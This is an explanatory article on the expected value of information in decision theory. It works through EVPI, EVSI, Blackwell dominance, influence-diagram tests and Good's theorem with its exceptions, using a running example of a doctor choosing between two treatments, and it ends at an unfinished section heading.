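# The expected value of information and how it guides learning agents

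## Choosing under uncertainty

The value of information is the gain that an agent can expect from learning something before it chooses. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it believes and wants, such as a doctor, a firm or a computer program that learns from its own results. A doctor orders a blood test, and an oil company pays for a survey before bidding on a tract, because the result might change what they do next. Decision theorists measure the value of information in the same units as the agent's other gains and losses, so the agent can compare it with what it must give up to get the information. For an agent that keeps learning, each further observation is usually, though not always, worth less than the last. This affects how long the agent should keep experimenting and how much further learning will add to its rewards or power.

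### States, actions and expected utility

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson described a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town the next day to take pictures, which he can do only if the weather is fine. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells the case, and it has all the parts that the theory needs. The weather is the *state*: a way the world might be, outside the photographer's control, about which he is unsure. Going and staying at home are his *actions*. Each action in each state leads to some outcome, and a *utility* is a number for how good he takes that outcome to be. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly he expects a state. To find the *expected utility* of an action, he multiplies its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the products:

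EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Here a is the action and s runs over the states. The rule is to take the action with the highest total. The choice depends on more than the probability of sunshine. Given the same forecast, a photographer who pays for his own ticket may stay at home while a salaried colleague goes out.

The usual justification for choosing by this sum is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It applies to an agent that has preferences over a rich enough set of actions, if those preferences meet a few conditions of coherence (for instance, an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). As Torsell sets out, such an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities, which are its own degrees of belief. The theorem leaves the zero and the unit of utility open, much as with temperature scales, so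 a value of information of 0.03 has no meaning until someone specifies the unit.

### A known treatment and an untested one

A doctor must choose between two treatments for a patient. Treatment A has a long record and succeeds with probability 0.6. Treatment B is new, and the doctor thinks every value of its success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform distribution). A doctor who knew how new drugs usually turn out would probably start with a narrower distribution, but the uniform one keeps the arithmetic short. A success has utility 1 and a failure has utility 0, so the expected utility of a treatment is the probability that it works.

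The doctor's probability that B will work on the next patient is 0.5, the average of all the rates between 0 and 1. For A, the probability is 0.6. With one patient to treat and no way to learn more, she should give A, even though there is a 40% chance that p is above 0.6 and B is the better treatment.

The two figures rest on very different amounts of evidence. Another patient on A would not change the 0.6, but another on B would change the 0.5 considerably, by an amount that can be calculated with a standard rule.

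### Signals and Bayes' rule

A *signal* is an observation whose probabilities depend on the unknown state. The result of giving B to one patient is a signal about p, since a success is likelier when p is high. The agent's probabilities before it sees the signal are its *prior*, and its probabilities afterwards are its *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a state s and a signal x:

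P(s | x) = P(x | s) · P(s) / P(x)

The left side is the probability of s given that the agent has seen x. On the right, P(x | s) is the probability of x if s is the true state, P(s) is the prior, and P(x) is the probability of x averaged across the states. Seeing the signal x shifts probability from states that made it unlikely to states that made it likely.

Because p can take any value between 0 and 1, the doctor works with a density, a curve whose height shows how much belief she puts near each value. Her prior density is 1 everywhere in that range. If B succeeds with one patient, she multiplies the prior density by p, the probability of a success when the rate is p, and divides by 1/2, the overall probability of a success. The posterior density is therefore 2p. Rates near 1 are now about twice as credible as they were, and rates near 0 have a density close to 0. The average rate is now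 the integral of p · 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. If B fails, the posterior density is 2(1 − p) and the average is 1/3.

Before the trial, the two results are equally likely, so the doctor's expected probability after it is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, or 0.5, which is also the doctor's starting probability. The two should match, because an agent that expected its probability to rise should have raised it already. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms derives this equality from a condition that an agent must accept if it regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning.

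Starting from the uniform prior, B's expected rate after r successes in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The uniform distribution belongs to the family of beta distributions. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, recommend such families because the posterior stays in the same family, so the doctor only has to keep track of two counts, r and n. She usually doesn't need to know why the trials stopped, whether by plan or because the money ran out.

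But the expected rate does not show how firm the belief is. Seven successes in ten trials give an expected rate of 2/3, the same as one success in one trial. After the ten trials, one more failure would lower the rate to 8/13, about 0.615, which is still above A. After the single success, a failure would lower it to 0.5, and the doctor would return to A.

Bayes' rule is a standard for reasoning that people often fail to meet. Howard (1983), a collection of papers on decision analysis, reprints a 1974 article in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told some subjects that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. After reading a short personality sketch of one member, both sets of subjects gave nearly the same probability that he was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds in one condition should have been more than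 five times the odds in the other. Both sets of subjects answered one half even when the psychologists had written the sketch to be useless. Results about an ideal Bayesian agent therefore apply to people, or to learning machines, only to the extent that they update roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

### Why a trial can be worth paying for

Suppose the doctor can watch one patient take B before she chooses for her own. If B fails, its expected rate drops to 1/3 and she gives A, as she would have done anyway. If B succeeds, its expected rate rises to 2/3, which is better than A's 0.6, so she switches to B. On average, B's expected rate is no higher after the trial than before it. The gain comes entirely from being able to choose B if it succeeds and stay with A if it fails. The value of the trial depends on how large the improvement is and how likely it is.

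If A's known rate were 0.7, the trial would be worth nothing for this choice. It would change the doctor's beliefs about B exactly as much as before, but a single success would raise B's estimated rate only to 2/3, so A would still be the better choice.

The gain is also an expectation, and a particular signal can mislead. If B's true rate is only 0.3, B will still succeed with the first patient three times in ten, and the doctor will then switch to the worse treatment. The engineer Ronald Howard calculated how often information leaves the decision-maker worse off in a small bidding problem. A firm bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which might be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which might be anything from 0 to 2. In the 1967 paper that Howard includes in the collection, learning the cost before bidding raises expected profit by only 1/96, and with probability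 7/32 the firm makes less than it would have without the information. Learning the lowest rival bid raises expected profit by 27/96. It changes the firm's plan much more, because the firm can bid just below the rival or stay out altogether, whereas learning the cost only moves its best bid between 1 and 1.5.

Raiffa and Schlaifer named two kinds of calculation. In *terminal analysis*, the doctor already has a result and picks the treatment with the higher expected utility. In *preposterior analysis*, she decides whether to run the trial at all. She finds the treatment she would give after each possible result, then averages the expected utilities of those choices, weighted by the probabilities she now gives to the results. In their framework, utility depends on the experiment as well as the final action, so this average includes the cost of the trial as well as its benefit.

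### Observing first, and learning by acting

So far the doctor has paid a fee or accepted a delay to see how B worked for somebody else's patient, and then made one choice. Many learning agents can learn about an option only by choosing it. If a doctor treats a long line of patients and sees how B performs only by giving it, every treatment is also an observation. Statisticians call this a bandit problem.

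Learning about B here means accepting a lower expected chance of success for the first patient, 0.5 instead of 0.6. If there are no later patients, nothing can make up for that loss. If there are a hundred, a success would let the doctor give the next ones a treatment that she expects to work two times in three, and the initial loss looks small by comparison. Whether she should try B therefore depends partly on how many choices are still to come (the *horizon*).

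Her choices also control what evidence she gets. When the trial was a separate event, she could learn about B while giving A. Here, a doctor who always gives the treatment that currently looks better will never try B, because its expected success rate starts at 0.5, below A's. She will never find out if B actually works nine times in ten. Even trying it once may not be enough, because such a treatment has a one in ten chance of failing with its first patient. Its expected rate would then fall to 1/3, and she would go back to A for good. If she overestimates B, the error tends to correct itself because she keeps giving B and sees it fail, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because she stops giving B and gets no new evidence about it.

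The calculation is also harder. Raiffa and Schlaifer distinguish fixed analysis, which evaluates a whole experiment at once, from sequential analysis, in which one decides after each result whether to make another observation. Their book covers only experiments suited to fixed analysis. A doctor who learns as she treats patients can hardly avoid sequential analysis, because how she should treat the tenth patient depends on what happened to the first nine.

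### Where the idea came from

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person should prefer to act on the one of two equal probabilities that has more evidence behind it, a question he found "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey answered it in a two-page manuscript, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, first published sixty years after his death (Ramsey, 1990). He showed that an agent's expected gain, plotted against its probability for some unknown proposition, forms a curve that bends upwards. He concluded that finding out a relevant fact for nothing raises the expected gain. Hosiasson reached a similar conclusion for a series of bets in 1931, but later writers on the subject mostly overlooked the paper.

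Statisticians approached the question differently, by asking when one experiment is better than another. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, an agent can achieve with it any expected losses that it could achieve with the other. By this definition, two patients on B are more informative than one, because the doctor can ignore the second result. Blackwell also showed that one experiment is more informative than another if someone with its result could simulate the other experiment by adding random noise. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that the two conditions are equivalent, without the restriction to finitely many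 outcomes that earlier proofs by Sherman and Stein had needed.

Raiffa and Schlaifer, at the Harvard Business School, then turned the theory into working methods for managers and statisticians. They thought it more likely than not that any given formula in their book had already been published. Howard introduced the subject to engineers in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" and its 1967 sequel, where he called perfect information "clairvoyance".

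The best-known proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, under Savage's assumptions, is in a three-page note of 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. He was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on all the known evidence to one based on only part of it, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer's example was a bet on a horse named Eclipse, where one probability of a win takes account only of the jockey and another takes account of everything known about the race. Good used the theory of choice to answer him, and remarked that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", Ayer and those who had discussed his paper, had overlooked its connection to the question. Torsell points out that Ramsey and Hosiasson had both seen the connection more than thirty years earlier.

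## How the value of information is defined and calculated

Suppose the doctor could learn treatment B's true success rate before choosing. If p turned out to be 0.9 she would give B, and if it turned out to be 0.3 she would give A. She can't know in advance which rate she will see, so she averages over all of them. That average, minus what she can expect by choosing now, is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI):

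EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

P(s) and U(a, s) are the prior probabilities and utilities from the expected-utility formula, and maxₐ is the highest value that any available action gives. The first term of the EVPI is the utility of the best action in each state, averaged over the states. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the highest average utility that any single action gives across the states.

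With probability 0.6, p is below 0.6, and the doctor gives A, which works 60% of the time. With probability 0.4, p is above 0.6, and she gives B, whose success rate then averages 0.8. Her expected success rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Without the information it is 0.60, so the EVPI is 0.08 successes for each later patient who gets the treatment she chooses.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit only for signals about the state used to calculate it. Even if the doctor knew p exactly, she would still be unsure whether B would work on a particular patient. If she could foresee that as well, she would give B in the half of cases where it works and A in the rest, for an expected success rate of 0.8 and a gain of 0.2.

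Real signals are usually noisy. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the value of a stated set of observations:

EVSI = Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

Here x is a possible result, P(x) is its probability before the agent sees it, and P(s | x) is the posterior probability of state s. The term before the minus sign is the average from Raiffa and Schlaifer's preposterior analysis, without the cost of the signal. The EVSI is again the average payoff when the agent chooses the best action after seeing the information, minus the expected payoff of the best action chosen without it. If every result revealed the state, the EVSI would equal the EVPI.

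After one trial of B, the doctor's expected rate is 2/3 if the trial succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. The average is 0.633, so the EVSI is 0.033. With two trials, the uniform prior makes zero, one and two successes equally likely, and B's expected rate becomes 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. She switches to B only if both trials succeed, so her expected rate is 0.6, 0.6 or 0.75. The average is 0.65, so the EVSI is 0.05.

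Tomasik (2013), in *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, describes the value of information as proportional to the chance of finding a better strategy times the expected improvement if one switches to it. The doctor's three values can all be split up this way:

| What she learns about B | Chance that she switches to B | Average improvement if she switches | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
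| Result of one trial | 1/2 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Results of two trials | 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| The exact rate p | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

She is less likely to switch after two trials than after one, but if she does switch, the switch is worth more than twice as much. If no result could make her switch, the value of the information would be zero. Conversely, if a signal is worth zero, some optimal plan ignores it. Zero is the minimum because an agent that can ignore a signal can do at least as well with it as without it.

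### What to pay for a signal

The *net value* of a signal is its EVSI minus its cost, in the same units. Suppose each trial costs the equivalent of 0.02 successes. If the doctor has one patient to treat after the trials, one trial has a net value of 0.013 and two trials have a net value of 0.01, so she should run just one. If she has two patients, both of whom will get the treatment she chooses, the gains double but the costs stay the same. One trial then has a net value of 0.047, and two trials have a net value of 0.06. The EVPI can rule out expensive studies before anyone designs them. For one patient, no study of p is worth more than 0.08, however large it is. A study that costs less than that may still not be worth running if its results are too noisy.

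The calculation is less simple when the agent pays in money. In Howard's bidding problem, which *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* presents as a question of what to pay a spy for the lowest rival bid, the firm's utility is its profit, so it should pay up to the expected gain in profit. But most people value an extra pound less as they get richer, and for them the gain in utility doesn't convert directly into a price. Such a person should pay at most the amount that makes their expected utility after buying and using the information equal to their expected utility without buying it.

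Suppose someone has £100 and their utility is the square root of their wealth. They can bet £44 at even odds that a fair coin will land heads. Without seeing the coin they decline, because the bet would leave them with £144 or £56, for an average utility of 9.74, and declining gives them 10. If they could see the coin first, they would bet only if it had landed heads, and their expected utility would be 11. A gift of £21 would also raise their utility from 10 to 11. Yet they should pay at most £20.79 to see the coin, since they pay even when it lands tails and they win nothing. A person who cared only about expected wealth would pay up to £22.

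Caution can also raise the amount a person would pay for information. Suppose the same cautious person has to bet £44 and can only choose heads or tails. Someone who cares only about expected wealth would pay up to £44 to see the coin, but the cautious person would pay up to about £49, because seeing it removes a risk they can't otherwise avoid. The accounting scholar Ronald Hilton reviewed what determines the value of information and concluded that attributes of the decision-maker and the decision setting have no consistent effect on it, although some attributes of the information system do.

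### Comparing the new choice with the old one

The value of a particular result is the difference in expected utility between the action the agent prefers after learning it and the action it would have taken before, with both evaluated under the new beliefs. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, treats the change in the agent's expected utility when the result arrives as a misleading shortcut for measuring this value.

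The two measures differ when news about the currently preferred option is bad. Suppose A's known rate were only 0.4, so that the doctor initially preferred B at 0.5. She runs one trial of B and it fails. B's expected rate drops to 1/3, and she switches to A. The trial improved her prospects by 0.067 even though her expected utility fell from 0.5 to 0.4, because without it she would have given B, whose expected rate is now 1/3.

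If the trial succeeds, her expected utility goes up from 0.5 to 0.667, but the trial has gained her nothing because she was going to give B anyway.

The two measures agree when averaged over both results. The changes of −0.1 and +0.167 average 0.033, and so do the improvements of 0.067 and zero. They have to agree because B's expected rate after the trial, averaged over the results, equals its expected rate before the trial. A doctor who weights every result by its probability will get the correct EVSI by either method. The mistake matters when someone judges a study by the one result it happened to give, or values a planned study by considering only the good result, which in this case makes no difference to the doctor's choice.

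### Why the values of two signals do not add

One trial of B is worth 0.033, and two trials are worth 0.05, which is less than twice as much. The second trial often supports a switch that the first would have caused anyway, and sometimes it reverses that switch. Two signals are *substitutes* in a decision if each is worth less when the agent already has the other.

A forecast and the weather itself are another such pair. artint.info's *12.3 Sequential Decisions*, part of an online textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home has utility 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and carrying it has utility 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains. With no information, the best choice is to leave it at home, for an expected utility of 70. With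 a forecast that is right more often than not, the best plan is to carry the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy, which raises expected utility to 77. If the person knows the weather for certain, expected utility is 91. The forecast alone is therefore worth 7 and knowing the weather is worth 21, but having both is still worth only 21, because the forecast adds nothing once the weather is known.

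Signals can also be *complements*, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If somebody wins a prize for saying whether two hidden coins match, seeing one coin is useless, but seeing both gives the answer. In the treatment example, with A's rate at 0.7, one trial of B is worth nothing. Two successes, however, would raise B's expected rate to 0.75, enough to justify switching to B, so a pair of trials is worth 0.017. A doctor who valued the trials one at a time would turn down both.

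Whether two signals are substitutes or complements can depend on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example in which each signal has two parts. The first part of either signal is enough to answer one question. The second parts together answer another question, but either one alone reveals nothing about it. The signals are substitutes if the agent gains more from predicting the answer to the first question, and complements if it gains more from predicting the answer to the second. In practice, an agent should therefore calculate the value of each set of signals as a whole.

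### Signals that are better for every decision

Which of two signals is better usually depends on the decision. The exceptions, given by Blackwell's theorem, are pairs where adding random noise to one signal could reproduce the other. The first signal is then at least as good for every decision and every prior.

Suppose a clerk copies the result of the doctor's single trial and gets it wrong 10% of the time. A reported success now raises B's expected rate only to 0.633, and the value of the report is 0.017, half the value of the original result. If the clerk got it wrong 20% of the time, the report would be worth nothing. The size of the loss depends on the decision, but the clerk's copy can never be worth more than the original.

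Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, puts the condition in terms of tables of probabilities. Write signal P as a table with a row for each state and a column for each result, so that each entry is the probability of that result in that state. Do the same for signal Q. Then P is at least as informative as Q if there is a table of noise M for which

P · M = Q

Each row of M gives the probabilities that one result of P turns into each result of Q. For the clerk, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The same M must apply in every state, because errors that depended on the state would carry information about it.

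If such a table M exists, P can't do worse than Q, because an agent with P can draw random numbers according to M, pretend to have seen Q, and act on that. It is harder to show that if P never does worse, a suitable M must exist. Börgers proves this with a game. One player picks a decision rule for Q, along with the losses it leads to, and tries to make the loss under a noisy version of P exceed the loss under Q. The opponent picks the noise and tries to prevent this. If P never does worse than Q, the opponent has a choice of noise that works against every decision rule. Under that noise, no result can be likelier in any state than it is under Q, because otherwise the first player could win by attaching a loss to just that result in that state. The probabilities in each row add up to 1 in both tables, so if none is higher, they must all be equal, and the noisy version of P is the same as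 Q.

Equivalently, a more informative signal spreads the agent's posteriors further apart without changing their average. After one success in one trial, B's expected success rate is 2/3. If the doctor runs another trial, that expected rate will rise to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or fall to 1/2 with probability 1/3, and these average 2/3. The wider spread gives her more chances to find that a different choice is better.

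#### Why most pairs have no ranking

The condition is hard to meet, because one signal ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every decision problem. Consider two medical tests for a disease that half of a group of patients have. The first detects half of the sick and never flags a healthy person. The second flags all the sick but also half of the healthy. A surgeon who will operate only if the disease is more than 90% likely can use the first test, since a positive result makes the disease certain. A positive result on the second raises the probability only to 2/3, which isn't enough. A doctor who will withhold a cheap drug only if the disease is less than 10% likely can use the second test, since a negative result rules the disease out. A negative result on the first still leaves a probability of 1/3. Each test is valuable in one decision and worthless in the other, so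 neither is a noisy copy of the other.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that a signal about two hypotheses ranks above another only if it can match every test based on the other without raising the probability of a false positive or a false negative. They also show how two unranked signals can become ranked when each is observed repeatedly. In one example, the first signal is a number between 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis every number is equally likely, and under the other higher numbers are likelier, with density 1/2 + s at the number s. The second signal is a yes or no, with yes having probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.63 under the second. If the hypotheses are equally likely, an agent that must guess which is true from one observation will be right 56.5% of the time with the yes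 or no and 56.25% of the time with the number. But a number close to 0 or 1 is stronger evidence than any single yes or no, and some decisions need strong evidence, so neither signal ranks above the other.

With a large enough sample of each, the numbers are better for every decision. Blackwell showed in 1951 that a better experiment remains better when both are repeated equally often, and wondered whether the converse holds. Examples like this one show that it doesn't. Mu and colleagues found that when there are two states, leaving aside certain borderline cases, one signal beats another in large samples exactly when it has higher Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how much a signal's probabilities differ between the states. So a learning agent that will make many observations can rank some sources of evidence that an agent with a single observation can't.

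*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) applies the same demanding standard to pairs of signals. It calls two signals substitutes only if, in every decision problem, each is worth less when the other is available, and complements only if each is worth more in every one. It reduces the question to a Blackwell comparison of two auxiliary signals constructed from the original pair. By this standard, two trials of B are neither complements nor substitutes, because they behave as substitutes when A's rate is 0.6 and as complements when it is 0.7.

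### Decision networks

In larger problems an agent makes several decisions, and some of them determine what it will know later. A *decision network*, or influence diagram, is a drawing of such a problem. Ovals stand for uncertain events, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility. An arrow into an uncertain event means that its probabilities depend on the event or decision the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision means that the agent will know the outcome of that earlier event or decision when it decides. The value of information about a variable X is the increase in the best plan's expected utility when an arrow is added from X to the decision. If the agent remembers what it learns, X also needs an arrow to every later decision.

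Poole and Mackworth's main example is a fire alarm story, which they introduce in artint.info's *8.3 Belief Networks*. Either a fire or tampering can set off the alarm, which makes people leave the building. Sam, an unreliable observer, reports whether people are leaving. Smoke depends only on whether there is a fire. After hearing Sam's report, the agent decides whether to check for smoke, which costs 20, and then whether to call the fire department, which costs 200. Failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000.

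There are 1,024 possible plans, and the textbook finds the best one by working backwards. For each combination of what the agent might know at the end (what Sam reported, whether the agent checked for smoke, and whether it saw any), the textbook works out whether the agent should call. It then fixes those choices and works out whether checking is worthwhile. The best plan is to check only if Sam reports people leaving and to call only if the agent sees smoke, which gives an expected utility of −22.6.

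The only benefit of checking is what the agent learns. If there is a report, the plan that includes checking contributes −5.01 to the total, and the best plan without it contributes −5.65, so the option of checking has a net value of about 0.6. Checking reduces utility by 20, but the agent checks only after a report, which happens about 3% of the time, so the average reduction is also about 0.6. Before subtracting that reduction, the information is worth about 1.2. The calculation needs no special rule for actions that gather information, because the agent compares all actions by their expected utility.

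artint.info's *12.4 The Value of Information and Control* then asks what a tampering sensor could be worth. If the agent knew about tampering when deciding whether to call, its expected utility would rise to −21.3, a gain of 1.3. If it also knew when deciding whether to check for smoke, expected utility would rise to −20.9, a gain of 1.7. Earlier information is worth more here because the agent can use it in both decisions. The most that anyone should give up for a tampering sensor, in units of utility, is therefore 1.7, even for one that never errs.

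The same network can be used to compare information with control. If the agent could decide whether tampering happened, as a building owner might by hiring guards, its expected utility would be −20.7, slightly better than if it only knew whether tampering had happened. Controlling the smoke without being able to see the fire would instead give an expected utility of −23.2, worse than in the original problem, because smoke that the agent makes or prevents itself is no longer evidence of a fire.

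### Testing which observations can matter

Sometimes the arrows alone are enough to show that an observation is useless, before anyone has estimated a single probability. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the test for a problem with one decision. To test an observation X, draw an arrow from X to the decision, and look at every path between X and the utilities that the decision can affect, ignoring which way the arrows point. The observation can't have value if every path is blocked, given the decision itself and everything else the agent observes. Two rules determine what blocks a path:

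- An observed variable blocks a path that runs through it, whether the arrows continue in one direction or lead outwards from that variable on both sides.
- A variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path *unless* the agent observes it or something further down the arrows from it.

In the decision to call the fire department, Sam's report would be useless if the agent could see the alarm itself, because the report is connected to the fire only through the alarm. Tampering has no causal connection with fire, so an agent with no evidence about the alarm would gain nothing from knowing about tampering. But tampering and fire both have arrows into the alarm, and Sam's report is downstream of it. By the rule about arrows that meet, having the report opens the path between tampering and fire. If someone has tampered with the alarm, the report is weaker evidence of a fire. This is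 why the tampering sensor had a positive value, and why the sensor and the report are complements.

Everitt and colleagues use the test to examine the incentives of machine-learning systems. In one example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the assumed network, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade, while gender affects none of these. The school can therefore have value as an input, but gender can't. Adding race as an input wouldn't help either, because race affects the grade only through the school, which the model already sees. Although race has no value of information here, the best predictions may still depend on it through the school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, and in their network it disappears if the university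 removes the school from the inputs.

If the test finds an open path, X has positive value for *some* probabilities and utilities that fit the network, but perhaps not for the actual ones. In the treatment example with A's rate at 0.7, the result of one trial passes the test but has no value. Earlier work had shown that observations that fail the test have no value, and Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based only on the arrows could rule out more observations.

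An agent that makes several decisions needs a longer procedure, which Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000. It removes an arrow into a decision if the arrow fails the test, then tests the others again, because removing one arrow can make another useless. It repeats this until every remaining arrow passes, and the order of removal doesn't affect the final network. An observation can't have value if its arrow has been removed. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the converse in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. If the arrow from an uncertain event remains, observing the event has positive value under some choice of probabilities and utilities.

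In the simplest case, X is a fair coin and the agent gets a utility of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. Observing X raises expected utility from 0.5 to 1. For longer paths with a single decision, the proof has the agent match a hidden bit that it can work out only by combining X with its other observations. With several decisions, the paths intersect, so van Merwijk and colleagues had to build a tree of them.

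The result requires that the agent can always find its best rule for a decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Agents that remember all their past observations and actions meet this condition, as do some that forget. The result also does not cover observations of the agent's own earlier decisions. An arrow representing such an observation can remain after the procedure even if the observation is never worth anything. For example, if two choices together determine an agent's utility, the agent can fix the first in advance and does not need to observe it.

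## Why free information cannot lower expected utility, and the exceptions

Before the result comes in, the doctor can't expect to do worse by watching a free trial of treatment B than by not watching it, because she can always ignore the result. I. J. Good made this argument exact in a 1967 proof. The proof holds for any utilities, which is one reason to think agents with very different goals would all seek information. But it relies on several assumptions, and an agent that violates one of them can have good reason to refuse free information, or even to pay to avoid it.

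### The proof

Let a₀ be the action that the agent would choose without the signal. After seeing a result x, the agent chooses whichever action is best under its posterior. Since a₀ is still available, that choice is at least as good as a₀:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(a₀, s)

This is true for every result. Now multiply both sides by P(x) and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of choosing after the signal. On the right, adding up P(x) · P(s | x) over the results gives back the prior P(s), so the right side becomes the expected utility of a₀, which is the best the agent can do by choosing now. Therefore:

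Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Skyrms points out that the two sides of the inequality differ only in the order of two operations, averaging over the results and picking the best action. An agent that picks after seeing the result can match its action to it.

The same argument can be shown on a graph of the doctor's expected success rate against B's expected rate. The line is flat at 0.6 while A is the better treatment, and climbs once B's expected rate passes 0.6. A graph made from the highest of several straight lines can bend upwards, as Ramsey's curve does, but never downwards. A trial may raise or lower B's expected rate, but leaves its average over the possible results unchanged. Because of the graph's shape, the doctor's average expected success rate can only stay the same or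 rise. For one trial, it rises from 0.6 to 0.633.

#### When the gain is more than zero

De Lara and Gossner (2022) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, for problems with finitely many states, free information leaves expected utility unchanged exactly when some action that was optimal under the prior stays optimal at almost every posterior.

The common shorthand that information has value if it might change what you do isn't quite right when there are ties. If A's known rate were exactly 2/3, a successful trial would only bring B level with A. The doctor might then switch to B, but she would gain nothing by it, so the trial would be worth zero.

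How far a signal must move an agent's beliefs to be worth anything depends on the agent's options. De Lara and Gossner's example has two states and three serious options. The first option yields 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the second yields 2 in both states, and the third yields 0 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. The second option is optimal whenever the probability of state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5. If the agent starts with a probability of 1/2, a signal that moves it to 0.4 or 0.6 is worth nothing. A signal that moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.2, all of it from the cases where the probability falls to 0.2 and the agent switches to the first option.

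### What the proof assumes

Good's proof depends on four assumptions about the agent and its situation:

- The agent ranks its plans by expected utility, using a single probability for each state.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.
- The signal is free, and the same actions are available afterwards with the same utilities.
- Observing doesn't change the state, the agent's choice is not itself evidence about the state, and nobody else behaves differently because the agent has observed.

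An agent that has to give something up to get a signal should compare that loss with the signal's value, as the doctor did with her trials. The loss may include delay or the distress of hearing bad news. The other assumptions are harder to replace.

### When observing or choosing is tied to the state

Skyrms illustrates one exception with a scene from an old Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When Abbott asks if he's sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate, but it used up the match. The proof doesn't apply here because it compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options.

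A series of free observations can also leave an agent worse off. If another free observation is always available and the decision has no deadline, an agent that accepts every observation never acts. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole plan for deliberating, including the chance that the plan never leads to a decision.

Another kind of exception arises when an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected them to take both. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent weights outcomes by their probability given that it takes the action. Taking one box is then worth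 $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so the agent takes one.

Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the opaque box and assumes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because that gets it $1,000 more. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The agent therefore expects $101,000 if it looks, so it declines the offer.

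Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action can cause. The box's contents are already fixed, so looking can do no harm. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds in this theory as long as the agent learns only about the state from the observation. A defender of evidential decision theory can answer that people who decline to look and take one box usually leave with more money. Whether refusing to look is a mistake therefore depends on a much older dispute about what makes a choice rational, which can't be resolved by appealing to the value of information.

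### When other people know that you know

Suppose someone has £100 and a 50% chance of losing it all, and their utility is the square root of their wealth. An insurer that knows no more than they do offers full cover at the fair price of £50. They buy it and end up with £50 whatever happens, which gives them a utility of 7.07. If they could secretly find out whether the loss was coming, they would buy cover only when it was, and their expected utility would rise to 8.54.

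Now suppose the insurer knows that the customer has found out. It will conclude that anyone who still wants cover is about to make a claim, so it will charge the full £100. The customer is left with either £100 or nothing, for an expected utility of 5. They would be better off if they had never been able to look. Promising to ignore the result doesn't help, because the insurer has no reason to believe them.

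In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related loss that occurs even if everybody learns the same thing. Suppose one farmer's crop fails in wet years and another's fails in dry years. Each will have £100 or nothing, so they agree to share, which guarantees each of them £50. If a perfect public forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a good year will refuse to share. With the same square-root utility, each farmer's expected utility, calculated before the forecast arrives, falls from 7.07 to 5.

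The theorem still holds for a person who learns in secret, as the figure of 8.54 shows. The harm in these cases comes from others changing their offers, so an agent deciding whether to get information should consider who will know about it.

### Doubts about one's own updating

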